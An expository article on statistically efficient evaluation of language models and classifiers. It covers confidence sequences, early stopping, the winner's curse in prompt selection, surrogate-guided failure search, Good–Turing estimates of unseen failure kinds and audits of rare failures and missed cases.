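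The size of the bets affects how soon the evaluator can stop. A bettor who stakes everything on each answer being acceptable gains 11.1% each time and reaches $20 after 29 acceptable answers, about as many as the rule of three requires. But that bettor loses everything at the first failure. The more cautious bettor above needs 56 acceptable answers in a row but can recover from failures.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, give the approximate number of labels a bet needs as

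ln(20) / g

where g is the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per label. If the true failure rate is 5%, the cautious bet has a g of 0.0167 and needs about 180 labels. If the true rate is 6.8%, it needs about 920, and the best constant bet for that rate needs about 470. Evaluators don't know the rate in advance, but they can adjust each bet to the labels so far, or divide the initial dollar among several bets.

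### Intervals that stay valid

An evaluator can build a *confidence sequence* by betting against every possible failure rate at once, starting with $1 for each. After each label, the interval contains the rates against which the evaluator has less than $20. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%, so the evaluator can stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

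In one simple version, the bettor initially considers all failure rates equally likely. That gives each possible number of failures, from 0 to n, a probability of 1/(n + 1). After f failures in n labels, the wealth of a bet against rate θ is

1 / ((n + 1) × (probability of f failures in n labels if the rate is θ))

After 27 failures in 400 labels, a 95% confidence sequence built from bets against each possible failure rate runs from 3.1% to 12.2%, the rates at which the betting wealth is still below 20 times its starting value. The Wilson interval runs from 4.7% to 9.6%, about half the width. It is narrower because it can use its whole 5% risk of error at one planned sample size, while a confidence sequence has to spread that risk over every moment at which the evaluator might stop. It would take about 1,500 labels for this sequence to match the Wilson interval's width at 400. Bets designed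 for low failure rates would narrow it, but a valid sequence is still wider at any given sample size than an interval meant for that size alone.

Methods that use AI judges also need more labels if they allow stopping at any time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined judge labels with actively chosen human ones to estimate human preferences on Chatbot Arena. Reaching an interval 10 points wide took about 870 human labels on average, 21% fewer than the 1,100 needed by the best competing method. But an ordinary interval of that width needs only 385 randomly chosen human labels and no judge, if the results are analysed once, at a sample size set in advance. An evaluator who needs a fixed precision and can choose the sample size beforehand is better off doing so. Early stopping is more useful for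 decisions, such as whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit, because easy cases can need far fewer labels than hard ones.

### Early stopping with active selection

*CELEUS* (2026), released in June, combines confidence sequences with a surrogate model and uneven selection. If gₘ is the surrogate's prediction for the case labelled on draw m, that draw gives the estimate

(failures found + failures predicted among the rest)/N + (yₘ − gₘ)/(N qₘ)

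This estimate adds predictions to the single-draw estimate behind LURE. It is unbiased whatever the earlier labels were, so the evaluator can bet on each draw. Cases where the surrogate seems likely to be wrong are more likely to be selected, and every case has at least 0.4 times the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

The tests used three classification benchmarks and six pairs of models, each pairing a surrogate of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a much larger target. The table gives the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval five points wide.

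| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | MMLU | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, standard betting | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| Uniform sampling, CELEUS's intervals | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

CELEUS used 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard betting. Most of that saving came from better intervals for sampling without replacement. The surrogate and active selection together saved a further 18% to 37% by these counts, although the paper's introduction reports 10% to 23%. If the sample size is fixed in advance and the interval is computed only once, a random sample of about 1,540 labels gives an interval this narrow at any failure rate. CELEUS needed two to four times as many labels.

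Part of the difference is an allowance for the gap between the pool and the wider population. This allowance accounts for about one of the five points for these large pools, but would account for about three points for the chatbot's 10,000 answers. A company that only wants the failure rate in its own log should therefore leave it out.

The guarantee held in a synthetic test designed to expose the problem. CELEUS's interval missed the true rate 2.1% of the time, within the nominal 5%, while Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups cases as labels arrive, missed it 16.1% of the time. The guarantee covers only the interval. The single-number estimate can still be biased when the results determine when labelling stops.

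Uneven selection can also delay early stopping. Suppose the chatbot's evaluator selects easy answers at a hundredth of the rate uniform sampling would, so that each failure among them counts 100 times. A bettor against the 10% hypothesis must keep enough money to cover such a failure, which limits the gain from any acceptable answer to about 0.1%. Reaching $20 would then take about 3,000 labels even if every answer was acceptable. The maximum gain is 11.1% under uniform sampling and about 6% under Neyman allocation's weights.

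*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) compares two ways of building confidence sequences, betting and a likelihood ratio like Wald's. Both used earlier models' results to predict which of 500 questions a new model would answer correctly. The data were all synthetic and covered five kinds of new model, some similar to the earlier ones and some not. With betting, a selection rule designed to gather evidence quickly did much worse than uniform sampling, even when given each question's true probability of success. The likelihood ratio did better than betting under uneven selection but worse when the predictions were bad. No selection rule was best in all five settings, so there is no general percentage reduction in labels to report. Betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all five, which makes it a sensible default.

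Zhou and colleagues designed a selection rule around the betting limit, for tests of whether an update has made a model better, worse or about the same. The rule keeps each prompt's chance of selection at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the AI judge's prediction. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, Neyman allocation rarely selects the prompt, although the opposite result would fall far below the prediction. Their rule selects it more often, which permits larger bets, and it needed fewer labels in total than every competing method. Under Neyman allocation, the test needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3%.

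### One guarantee or fifty-seven

The number of guarantees an evaluator asks for can matter more than the selection rule. In September 2026, Hait compared designs for showing that Llama 3 70B was better than Mixtral 8x7B on MMLU, where the true difference was about 10 points. Each simulated evaluation drew a question and a prompt wording from existing results and compared the two models' answers.

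A pooled design, which drew questions in the same mix of subjects as the final average and used one confidence sequence, needed a median of 305 evaluations. A stratified design, which combined a separate confidence sequence for each of the 57 subjects, needed 23,985 to 30,385 even with the best allocation, depending on how the average weighted the subjects. The pooled design therefore used about 99% fewer evaluations.

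The stratified design needs so many evaluations for two reasons. Each of its 57 intervals gets only 1/57 of the 5% risk of error, which makes it wider. Adding the widths then allows for all 57 estimates being wrong in the same direction, when in practice many of the errors would cancel out. If the subjects are equal in size and variability, the number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to the number of subjects.

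Hait acknowledges that this stratified design is deliberately conservative if the evaluator only wants the overall average. Other methods sample by stratum but test the average directly, and the study didn't compare them numerically. The result is therefore a warning against requiring a separate guarantee for every topic, not against stratified sampling itself. There is also a compromise that needs fewer evaluations for a company unsure which mix of questions its customers will ask. With more frequent checks, showing that Llama was better under one chosen mix took about 200 evaluations, showing it under all three mixes took 285, and reporting a valid interval for each mix took 445.

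### The Bayesian position

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that looking at the data to decide when to stop should change the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator has found one failure in 20 labels. The plan could have been to label 20 answers or to stop at the first failure. In an ordinary test of whether the failure rate is as high as 10%, a result at least this good has a 39% chance under the first plan and a 14% chance under the second.

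A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate θ by the probability of the observed labels. Under both plans, the probability of the labels is proportional to θ(1 − θ)¹⁹. Only the constant factor differs, and it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Both plans therefore give the same *posterior* distribution, which is Beta(2, 20) if the prior is flat.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in August, builds on this principle. It introduces optstop, a tool for evaluations that run each question several times. The tool models results for individual questions and for the whole task, and stops when the 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is less than five points wide. It can also stop if the interval has almost stopped narrowing. If the AI model succeeds on fewer than 1% of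 attempts, the interval has to be five times narrower, which matters when a rare success would reveal a dangerous capability.

Pilditch tested early stopping in nine settings, covering yes-or-no, graded and continuous scores at low, medium and high performance. The full plan was about 200 questions with ten attempts each. Stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. These savings are in model runs, and ten attempts per question left many that could be removed. An evaluation with one expert label per answer would save less.

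Frequentists object that a logically consistent posterior can still mislead too often. Suppose an evaluator starts with a flat prior and stops once the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 10% reaches 95%. If the first 28 answers are all acceptable, labelling stops there. A chatbot that fails on exactly 10% of answers has a 5% chance of passing this way, and more chances to pass if labelling continues. With no limit on labels, it is certain to pass eventually. Bayesians reply that if chatbots' true failure rates followed the prior, at least 95% of those that passed would have rates below 10%. That guarantee is reasonable for someone who trusts the prior, but a regulator worried about one borderline chatbot may prefer the betting guarantee.

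Pilditch describes the five-point width as a target for precision and says it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

Pilditch also warns that choosing questions adaptively can invalidate the stopping decisions. A Bayesian can ignore the reason for stopping only if the model of the data accounts for how the evaluator chose the cases. If the chatbot's evaluator labels hard answers first and treats them as typical, the posterior will settle near 30%, and the interval may become narrow enough to stop before the evaluator reaches any easy answers. Pilditch therefore recommends labelling in random order.

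### The winner's curse

Choosing the best-scoring of many systems biases the result in the same way as choosing the best of many moments to stop labelling. Suppose a company tries ten prompts for its chatbot, all with a true failure rate of 6.8%, and scores each on 400 questions. If their sampling errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 4.9%. If all ten answer the same questions and share about half their failures, it will average about 5.4%. This bias is called the *winner's curse*, and it arises because each prompt's estimate is unbiased on its own, but the lowest of the ten is usually too low by chance.

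Real differences between the systems reduce the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten). Even a single candidate can have the problem if the company adopts it only when it looks better. Suppose a new prompt is truly one point worse, and the standard error of the comparison is one point. It will look better 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will flatter it by about 1.5 points on average.

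*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. The company finishes its search and freezes a shortlist of prompts, then evaluates them on a separate set of questions. SIREN splits these questions in half ten times, each time using one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the prompts. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits.

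The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models. Reporting the best prompt's score overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. However, that comparison favours SIREN because the reference value was the expected score under SIREN's own weighting. This weighting gives a prompt with 30% accuracy only about 5% more weight than one with 25%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. Some of the apparent overstatement therefore arises because the best prompt really is better than average. The researchers acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule. A company that will use only the winning prompt needs an estimate for that prompt rather than a weighted average across the shortlist.

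In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) correct the top score on a leaderboard without new questions. From the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew 268 at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 systems again. Each time, they measured how much better the new leader did on the drawn tasks than on the full set. They multiplied the average difference by √(268/500), because smaller samples are noisier, and subtracted the result from the original leader's score.

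The correction for first place lowered the leaderboard's top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The data couldn't establish the order of the 13 systems in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When the researchers chose winners on half the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73, so some of the bias remained.

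Confidence sequences alone don't remove the winner's curse, because testing ten prompts gives ten chances of a false pass. Requiring each bet to reach $200 instead of $20 keeps the total risk at 5%, but takes about 77% more labels per prompt. Choosing the winner first and then labelling a fresh random sample of its answers is often cheaper. If the company collects 400 new labels and checks the result only once, as planned, an ordinary confidence interval is valid no matter how many prompts it tried.

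## How can a small budget find kinds of failure nobody has listed?

A random sample is good for estimating a failure rate but is a slow way to learn how a system fails. In a sample of 400 answers from the chatbot's log, most will be acceptable, and many of the 27 or so failures will probably be repeats of a few common kinds. Labelling 400 hard answers instead would find about 120 failures but would not measure the overall rate.

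Finding more failures doesn't guarantee finding more kinds of failure. Suppose ten of the 10,000 answers quote a competitor's prices, a kind of failure nobody has thought of. A random sample of 400 has about a 34% chance of including at least one. Labelling 400 of the 2,000 hard answers instead raises the chance to 89% if all ten are hard answers, but lowers it to zero if all ten are easy ones. A search therefore needs a good guess about where failures are likely, and some protection in case the guess is wrong.

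### Difficult tasks and representative tasks

In November, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured this conflict for AI agents. It used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks to work out what an evaluator would have learned by running only some of the tasks. The 14 main strategies for choosing tasks used only information available before any run, such as the task's text. Some were designed to cover the whole range of tasks, while others started with the hardest, for example by having Claude Sonnet 5 rate each task on five aspects of difficulty.

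The table shows median results for 13 agents when the evaluator runs 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Category partition groups tasks by features such as repository and length, then takes one task from each group in turn.

| Strategy | Failures found | Error in success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
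| Tasks rated most difficult | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Choosing difficult tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found, but it made the agents look far worse than they are. Weights can't correct the estimate, because the strategy picks tasks in a fixed order, so the easier ones have no chance of being picked. Across the ten benchmarks, all six difficulty-based strategies found more failures than random sampling but gave less accurate estimates.

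Category partition had the best average rank for estimation, but it picks tasks in a fixed order, so its estimates may be biased. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling.

The search for difficult tasks looks less impressive once cost is considered, because difficult tasks take more computation. Spending $80 on randomly chosen tasks would have revealed about 49 failures, compared with 53 from the difficult tasks. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, difficult tasks revealed 26 failures for $61, while random tasks revealed 19 for $37, which is more per dollar. Choosing difficult tasks is therefore most useful when the main expense is an expert's time on each output. Asgari and colleagues also counted failures without sorting them into kinds, so the 53 failures could include many repeats.

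### How ProEval learns from earlier models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) used one surrogate model both to estimate a failure rate and to search for failures. The surrogate, a *Gaussian process*, gives every question a predicted chance of failure, a variance that measures the uncertainty of that prediction, and a covariance with every other question. Item response theory summarises a model by its ability, but a Gaussian process can also learn that failures on two particular questions tend to occur together.

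A small example shows how it works. Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | failed | passed | passed | 0.50 |
| B | failed | passed | passed | passed | 0.25 |
| C | passed | passed | failed | passed | 0.25 |

The averages are the initial predictions for a new model. If m(x) is the prediction for question x, and the evaluator labels question a with result y (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the new prediction for x is

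m(x) + Cov(x, a) / (Var(a) + σ²) × (y − m(a))

where σ² allows for noise in the labels. Suppose there is no noise and the new model fails question A. From the table, Var(A) is 1/3, Cov(B, A) is 1/6 and Cov(C, A) is −1/6. The prediction for B rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the prediction for C falls to 0. This matches the earlier results: of the two models that failed A, one failed B and neither failed C.

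*Bayesian quadrature* estimates the failure rate by averaging the predictions over all the questions. Here the estimate rises from 33% to 50% after one label. Like active surrogate estimation, Bayesian quadrature uses no weights, so systematic errors in the predictions bias the result.

To estimate a failure rate, ProEval picks the question whose label would most reduce the variance of the estimate. If T is a model's total number of failures, that means the question with the highest value of

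Cov(a, T)² / (Var(a) + σ²)

The score is 0.33 for question A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C, so ProEval would select B first. Labeling C would add no information about the total, because the earlier models' results on C were unrelated to how many questions they failed overall. The scores don't depend on the new labels, so an evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance and send it to several raters at once.

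If no earlier model has answered the questions, ProEval compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then makes similar predictions for questions with similar meanings.

### The claim of 8 to 65 times fewer samples

ProEval's estimates were often very accurate when it had other models' results on the same questions. With 1% of the questions labeled, its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.1 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Random sampling was off by 6.2 points on average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the error was 1.3 points for ProEval and 4.0 for random sampling.

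Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true rate. It often needed only one or two labels, which contain very little information about a model, so nearly all the accuracy came from earlier models' results. A company without those results would first have to pay to collect them.

A user also can't tell when the estimate has come within 1 point of the true rate without knowing that rate. An estimate can even be that close by luck. If an evaluator labels 15 random answers from the chatbot's log and finds one failure, the estimate is 6.7%, only 0.1 points from the true rate. About 38% of random samples of 15 contain exactly one failure, even though the standard error is 6.5 points.

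The variance that the Gaussian process calculates for its estimate does not show whether the new model is a poor match for the earlier ones. Once the surrogate is fitted, the variance depends on which questions the evaluator has labelled, not on the results, so it would keep shrinking even if the new model contradicted every prediction.

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but only if the new model and the earlier ones come from the same population, an assumption LURE doesn't need. Their limit on the size of the error is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions, but they had 16 models and at least 700 questions per benchmark.

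Poorly matched models can cause large errors. With the surrogate fitted to just two earlier models on GSM8K, a badly chosen pair raised the error up to 100-fold. Even when the surrogate used more models, ProEval's error for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K was 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling.

To limit this problem, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and learns only from those in the new model's group. It gives no estimate if the group contains fewer than three earlier models, which happened in 17 of 78 tests. Its average error was 2.7 points in the other 61 tests, and 3.9 points over all 78 when it always gave an estimate. But learning from every earlier model, without grouping or withholding estimates, gave an average error of 2.8 points. The typical error was slightly lower with grouping, but an evaluator loses little accuracy by using the simpler method.

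### Searching for likely but unexplored failures

To search for failures, ProEval considers only the cases for which

m(x) + β × SD(x) ≥ λ

where SD(x) is the square root of the variance, λ is the threshold for a likely failure and β controls how much benefit of the doubt uncertain cases get. Among these cases, it picks the one with the highest variance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0. A refund answer with a prediction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 qualifies, and so does a delivery answer with a prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. ProEval picks the delivery answer, because the refund answer would probably only confirm what the evaluator already knows.

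ProEval can also have a language model write new test cases. It shows the writer several questions that seem likely to cause failures and asks for a new one with the same pattern of reasoning. Since the writer tends to imitate the subject matter too, another version of the method assigns a topic. It chooses the topic with the highest value of

(share of the topic's cases that failed) + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

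where n is the number of cases so far and nᵢ is the number on that topic. If 6 of 10 refund cases failed and neither of 2 delivery cases did, refunds score 1.30 and delivery scores 1.58, so the next case is about delivery.

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 cases per run, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. The table gives the share of cases that failed. The ranges cover two versions of the surrogate.

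| Test cases | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, chosen at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing questions, chosen by ProEval | 46.0–48.0% | 28.0–30.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, based on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions, based on ProEval's examples | 33.0–40.3% | 20.7–27.7% |
| New questions, ProEval's examples and assigned topics | 26.0–33.0% | 20.7–31.3% |

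ProEval was good at choosing existing questions that models fail, with failure rates of up to 48% on StrategyQA and 30% on GSM8K. The chosen questions were more similar in meaning than random ones, though, so the number of distinct problems probably grew by less than the number of failures.

Guiding how new questions are written had mixed results. On StrategyQA, asking Gemini 3 Pro for questions without guidance produced more failures than one of the versions with assigned topics, and nearly as many as two other guided versions. The unguided questions were more alike, so some of their failures may be near-repeats. Guidance helped much more on GSM8K and with other target models. GPT-5's failure rate on StrategyQA was 5.1% without guidance and 15.4% to 18.9% with it.

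Some of the failures are doubtful because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference answers. Four of the paper's authors solved 80 of the new questions and found that 8 reference answers were wrong. On five of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash had given the same wrong answer, so the scoring counted its failures as successes. On two others it had given a different wrong answer, and on the last its answer was right but its reasoning was bad. The researchers conclude that the true failure rates are higher than reported.

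That conclusion assumes that every question has a right answer. One of the paper's examples of a discovered failure is an age puzzle in which one condition makes Quinton 25½ years old and the other makes him 13⅓. A search for disagreements with reference answers will tend to collect faulty questions like this one, so people still need to check what it finds.

### Exploiting a known failure or exploring for others

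After finding a failure, an evaluator can examine similar cases to learn how far the problem extends, or look elsewhere for a different one. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, built a search method that lets the evaluator adjust the balance between the two. They define a *failure pattern* as a connected group of misclassified cases that meets a chosen minimum size, which was ten in their tests. Two cases are connected if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. In one dataset of photographs, the patterns included tilted pictures and pictures with dark backgrounds.

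Their method also uses a Gaussian process to predict the chance of failure, then selects a batch of 25 cases that are likely to fail and different from one another. It scores a batch by the determinant of a matrix. For just two cases with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and similarity s, the score is

(w + (1 − w)p₁) × (w + (1 − w)p₂) − (ws)²

where w is the weight on diversity, from 0 to 1. Suppose one possible pair consists of near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9 and an 80% chance of failure each. Another pair has a similarity of only 0.1, but its failure probabilities are 80% and 20%. With w at 0.5, the near-duplicates win by 0.61 to 0.54. With w at 0.75, the different cases win by 0.75 to 0.45.

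Once the labels confirm a pattern, the method treats the cases in it as if the classifier had got them right. This lowers the predicted chance of failure for similar cases, so the search moves elsewhere. Without this step, a search that targets likely failures could use the rest of its budget on the first problem it found.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on 15 image datasets with about 6,000 images each. The table gives the average share of patterns found after labelling 10% and 20% of the images, and the share of images labelled before the first pattern appeared.

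| Method | Patterns found with 10% labelled | Patterns found with 20% labelled | Labelled before first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| Likely failures only (w = 0) | 24% | 33% | 11% |
| w = 0.25 | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| w = 0.5 | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| w = 0.75 | 14% | 24% | 17% |
| Diversity only (w = 1) | 0% | 7% | 36% |

Using the failures found so far clearly helped, but no single balance was best across datasets. With 20% of the images labelled, equal weights found 52% of the patterns in the datasets where most errors belonged to a pattern, while searching only for likely failures found 38%. In the datasets with the most scattered errors, equal weights found 14% and searching only for likely failures found 29%. Even the setting with the best average in the table missed two-thirds of the patterns after about 1,200 labels.

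The definition of a pattern also puts uniform sampling at a disadvantage. If a pattern has 50 members, a random 10% of the images will include about five of them, too few to count as a discovery, though a person might recognise the problem after seeing two or three. The method also assumes that the surrogate will represent failures of the same kind similarly. This is probably true of photographs with dark backgrounds, but a chatbot may invent company policies in conversations on topics as different as refunds, delivery and passwords.

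### When to stop searching

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes an economic rule for deciding when to stop buying labels. If a label costs c, finding a failure is worth v to the evaluator and the next case fails with probability p, the next label is worth buying while pv is greater than c, so the evaluator should stop when p falls to c/v. If labels cost $4 and each failure is worth $80, that threshold is 5%.

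AdaStop labels the cases the model is least sure about first and estimates p from the last 20 labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it had found 79% of one classifier's 1,196 errors when it stopped, after labelling 23.5% of 10,000 images. Across six combinations of dataset and classifier, it found 65% to 84% of the errors with 9% to 30% of the labels.

With a window of 20 labels, the measured failure rate can only be a multiple of 5%, so a rate below 5% means 20 correct results in a row. This explains why AdaStop stopped at the same point for every threshold the researchers tried from 1% to 5%, although they attribute it to sharp drops in the failure rate. Twenty correct results are also weak evidence, because if 10% of the next cases are still failures, there is a 12% chance of seeing none in 20. When Shen and colleagues waited for 50 correct results in a row, the search found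 90% of the errors with 33% of the labels. By their measure, which valued each failure at 20 times the cost of a label, this was about 10% more valuable than the default rule.

The rule assumes that failures become steadily rarer as the search continues. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong if a model has several separate clusters of failures. For example, a search that starts with uncertain cases could stop before it reaches a group of confident mistakes. They tested AdaStop only on image classifiers, which give a probability for each possible label, so its savings may not carry over to chatbots.

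AdaStop also gives every failure the same value. An evaluator who wants to know what can go wrong learns much less from the fortieth invented refund policy than from the first. That evaluator needs to know how likely the next label is to reveal a new kind of failure.

### Estimating what remains unseen

The *Good–Turing estimate* gives that chance for random samples. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n randomly found failures include f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about

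f₁ / n

Suppose an evaluator has found 60 failures by random sampling and sorted them into 12 kinds, five of which appear only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then 5/60, or about 8%. Estimating that chance from the observed frequencies alone would give zero, because the 12 known kinds already account for 100% of the sample.

To see why the formula works, imagine setting aside each of the 60 failures in turn and asking whether its kind appears among the other 59. It is missing only if that kind appeared once, which is true of 5 of the 60. In symbols, if kind k makes up a share pₖ of all failures, the average value of f₁/n is

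sum over kinds of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

On average, the estimate exactly equals the chance of seeing a new kind after n − 1 failures, so it is slightly too high after n failures. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017).

The estimate also helps the evaluator decide when to stop. At a failure rate of 6.8%, finding 60 failures takes about 880 random labels. Five new kinds in 880 labels is one per 176 labels, or about 15 hours of work. At $47 an hour, finding the next new kind by random sampling will cost about $700, which the evaluator can compare with the value of finding it.

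The 8% figure is rough because it is based on only five kinds seen once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that holds for any mix of kinds, but with 60 failures its margin of error is more than 25 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If the evaluator puts the five kinds seen once into a single "other" category, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero. Even when the chance of a new kind is small, many rare kinds may remain unseen, including serious ones.

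Software testers use the same formula. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species and compares each random input to an animal caught in the wild. Residual risk is the chance that more testing of the same kind will reveal something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using it to judge whether an attacker might find a vulnerability that the testers missed, but only if the attacker's tools and resources are no better than theirs.

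The formula fails after an adaptive search because it requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Suppose the evaluator uses the 60 random failures to look for similar ones and finds 60 more, all of known kinds, including four of the five kinds that had appeared only once. Only one kind now appears once among the 120 failures, so the estimate drops from 8% to under 1%. But the evaluator did not look for new kinds, and the chatbot is just as likely as before to show one to a customer. A search that favours diversity can instead make the estimate too high. If it finds 30 failures of 30 different kinds, the estimate is 100%.

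After an adaptive search, an evaluator can still measure what it missed by freezing the list of known kinds of failure and then labelling a fresh random sample. If 5 of the 60 failures in that sample are of kinds not on the list, the list misses about 8% of failures, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 18%. This works however the evaluator built the list, because the new sample played no part in it. The same labels give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but a kind of failure that affects only one answer in several thousand will probably not appear in the sample.

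## How can failures too rare for an ordinary sample be measured?

Suppose the chatbot very occasionally reveals one customer's address to another, and the company wants to show that this happens in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. By the rule of three, it must label 300,000 random conversations and find no failures. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about $1.2 million at $47 an hour. Even a chatbot with a true failure rate of one in 200,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test.

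Rates this low matter for a widely used system. If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 conversations and handles a million a day, it fails ten times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that, for this reason, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. Finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence that a system has none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. That result shows only that the misgrading rate is below about 0.11%.

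### Filtering, and what the filter leaves behind

A common way to save labels is to run a cheap classifier over every conversation and have people label only the ones it flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and 400 of those are failures. This finds failures efficiently, but 400 is only a minimum for the total, because the classifier may have missed others.

To check, the company labels a random 300 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 9,990, could still be failures. If that many were, the classifier would have missed 96% of all failures. The table shows how slowly the upper bound on the failure rate falls as the company labels more conversations without finding a failure.

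| Unflagged conversations labelled, with no failures | Failures that could remain | Share of failures the classifier must have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 12% |
| 7,500 | 400 | 50% |
| 67,500 | 44 | 90% |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, so most of the labels should go there. The company labelled 1,000 flagged conversations and 300 unflagged ones. If it had labelled only 300 flagged conversations, it would still have known the number of failures among them to within about 50. Using the other 1,000 labels on unflagged conversations could then have lowered the upper limit on missed failures from 9,990 to about 3,000.

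*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the flagged cases alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses. It also shows that ruling out m misses among N₀ unflagged cases takes on the order of N₀/m labels from those cases, even if the evaluator labels every flagged case and chooses each unflagged one based on earlier labels. Simple random sampling is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible method, and using far fewer labels requires assumptions about the unexamined cases.

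Treating the failures found among flagged conversations as the total assumes that the classifier misses almost none. A single failure among the 300 labelled unflagged conversations would be strong evidence against that assumption, since it would suggest about 3,330 misses. Finding no failures would be much weaker evidence for it, because even if the classifier had missed 100 failures, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including one.

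### Checking the discarded documents in a lawsuit

Lawyers have the same problem when a company must hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read the most promising ones, and someone has to decide when to stop. *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents the lawyers have found, and *elusion* is the share of the unread documents that are relevant.

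*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common rule called "accept on zero". Lawyers sample the documents they haven't read and stop reviewing if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they retrain the software on the sample, read more documents and sample again. The rule is invalid for the same reason as repeated significance tests, because each try is another chance to pass by luck. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Over three tries, the chance of at least one such sample is about 75%, if the lawyers find few relevant documents in between.

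Lewis and colleagues propose drawing the random sample before the review starts and having separate people label it. The main review then continues until it has found enough of the relevant documents in that sample. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall with 14 relevant documents in the sample, the review has to find all 14. A review with 80% recall would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The required number is 28 if the sample has 30 relevant documents, and 135 if it has 158.

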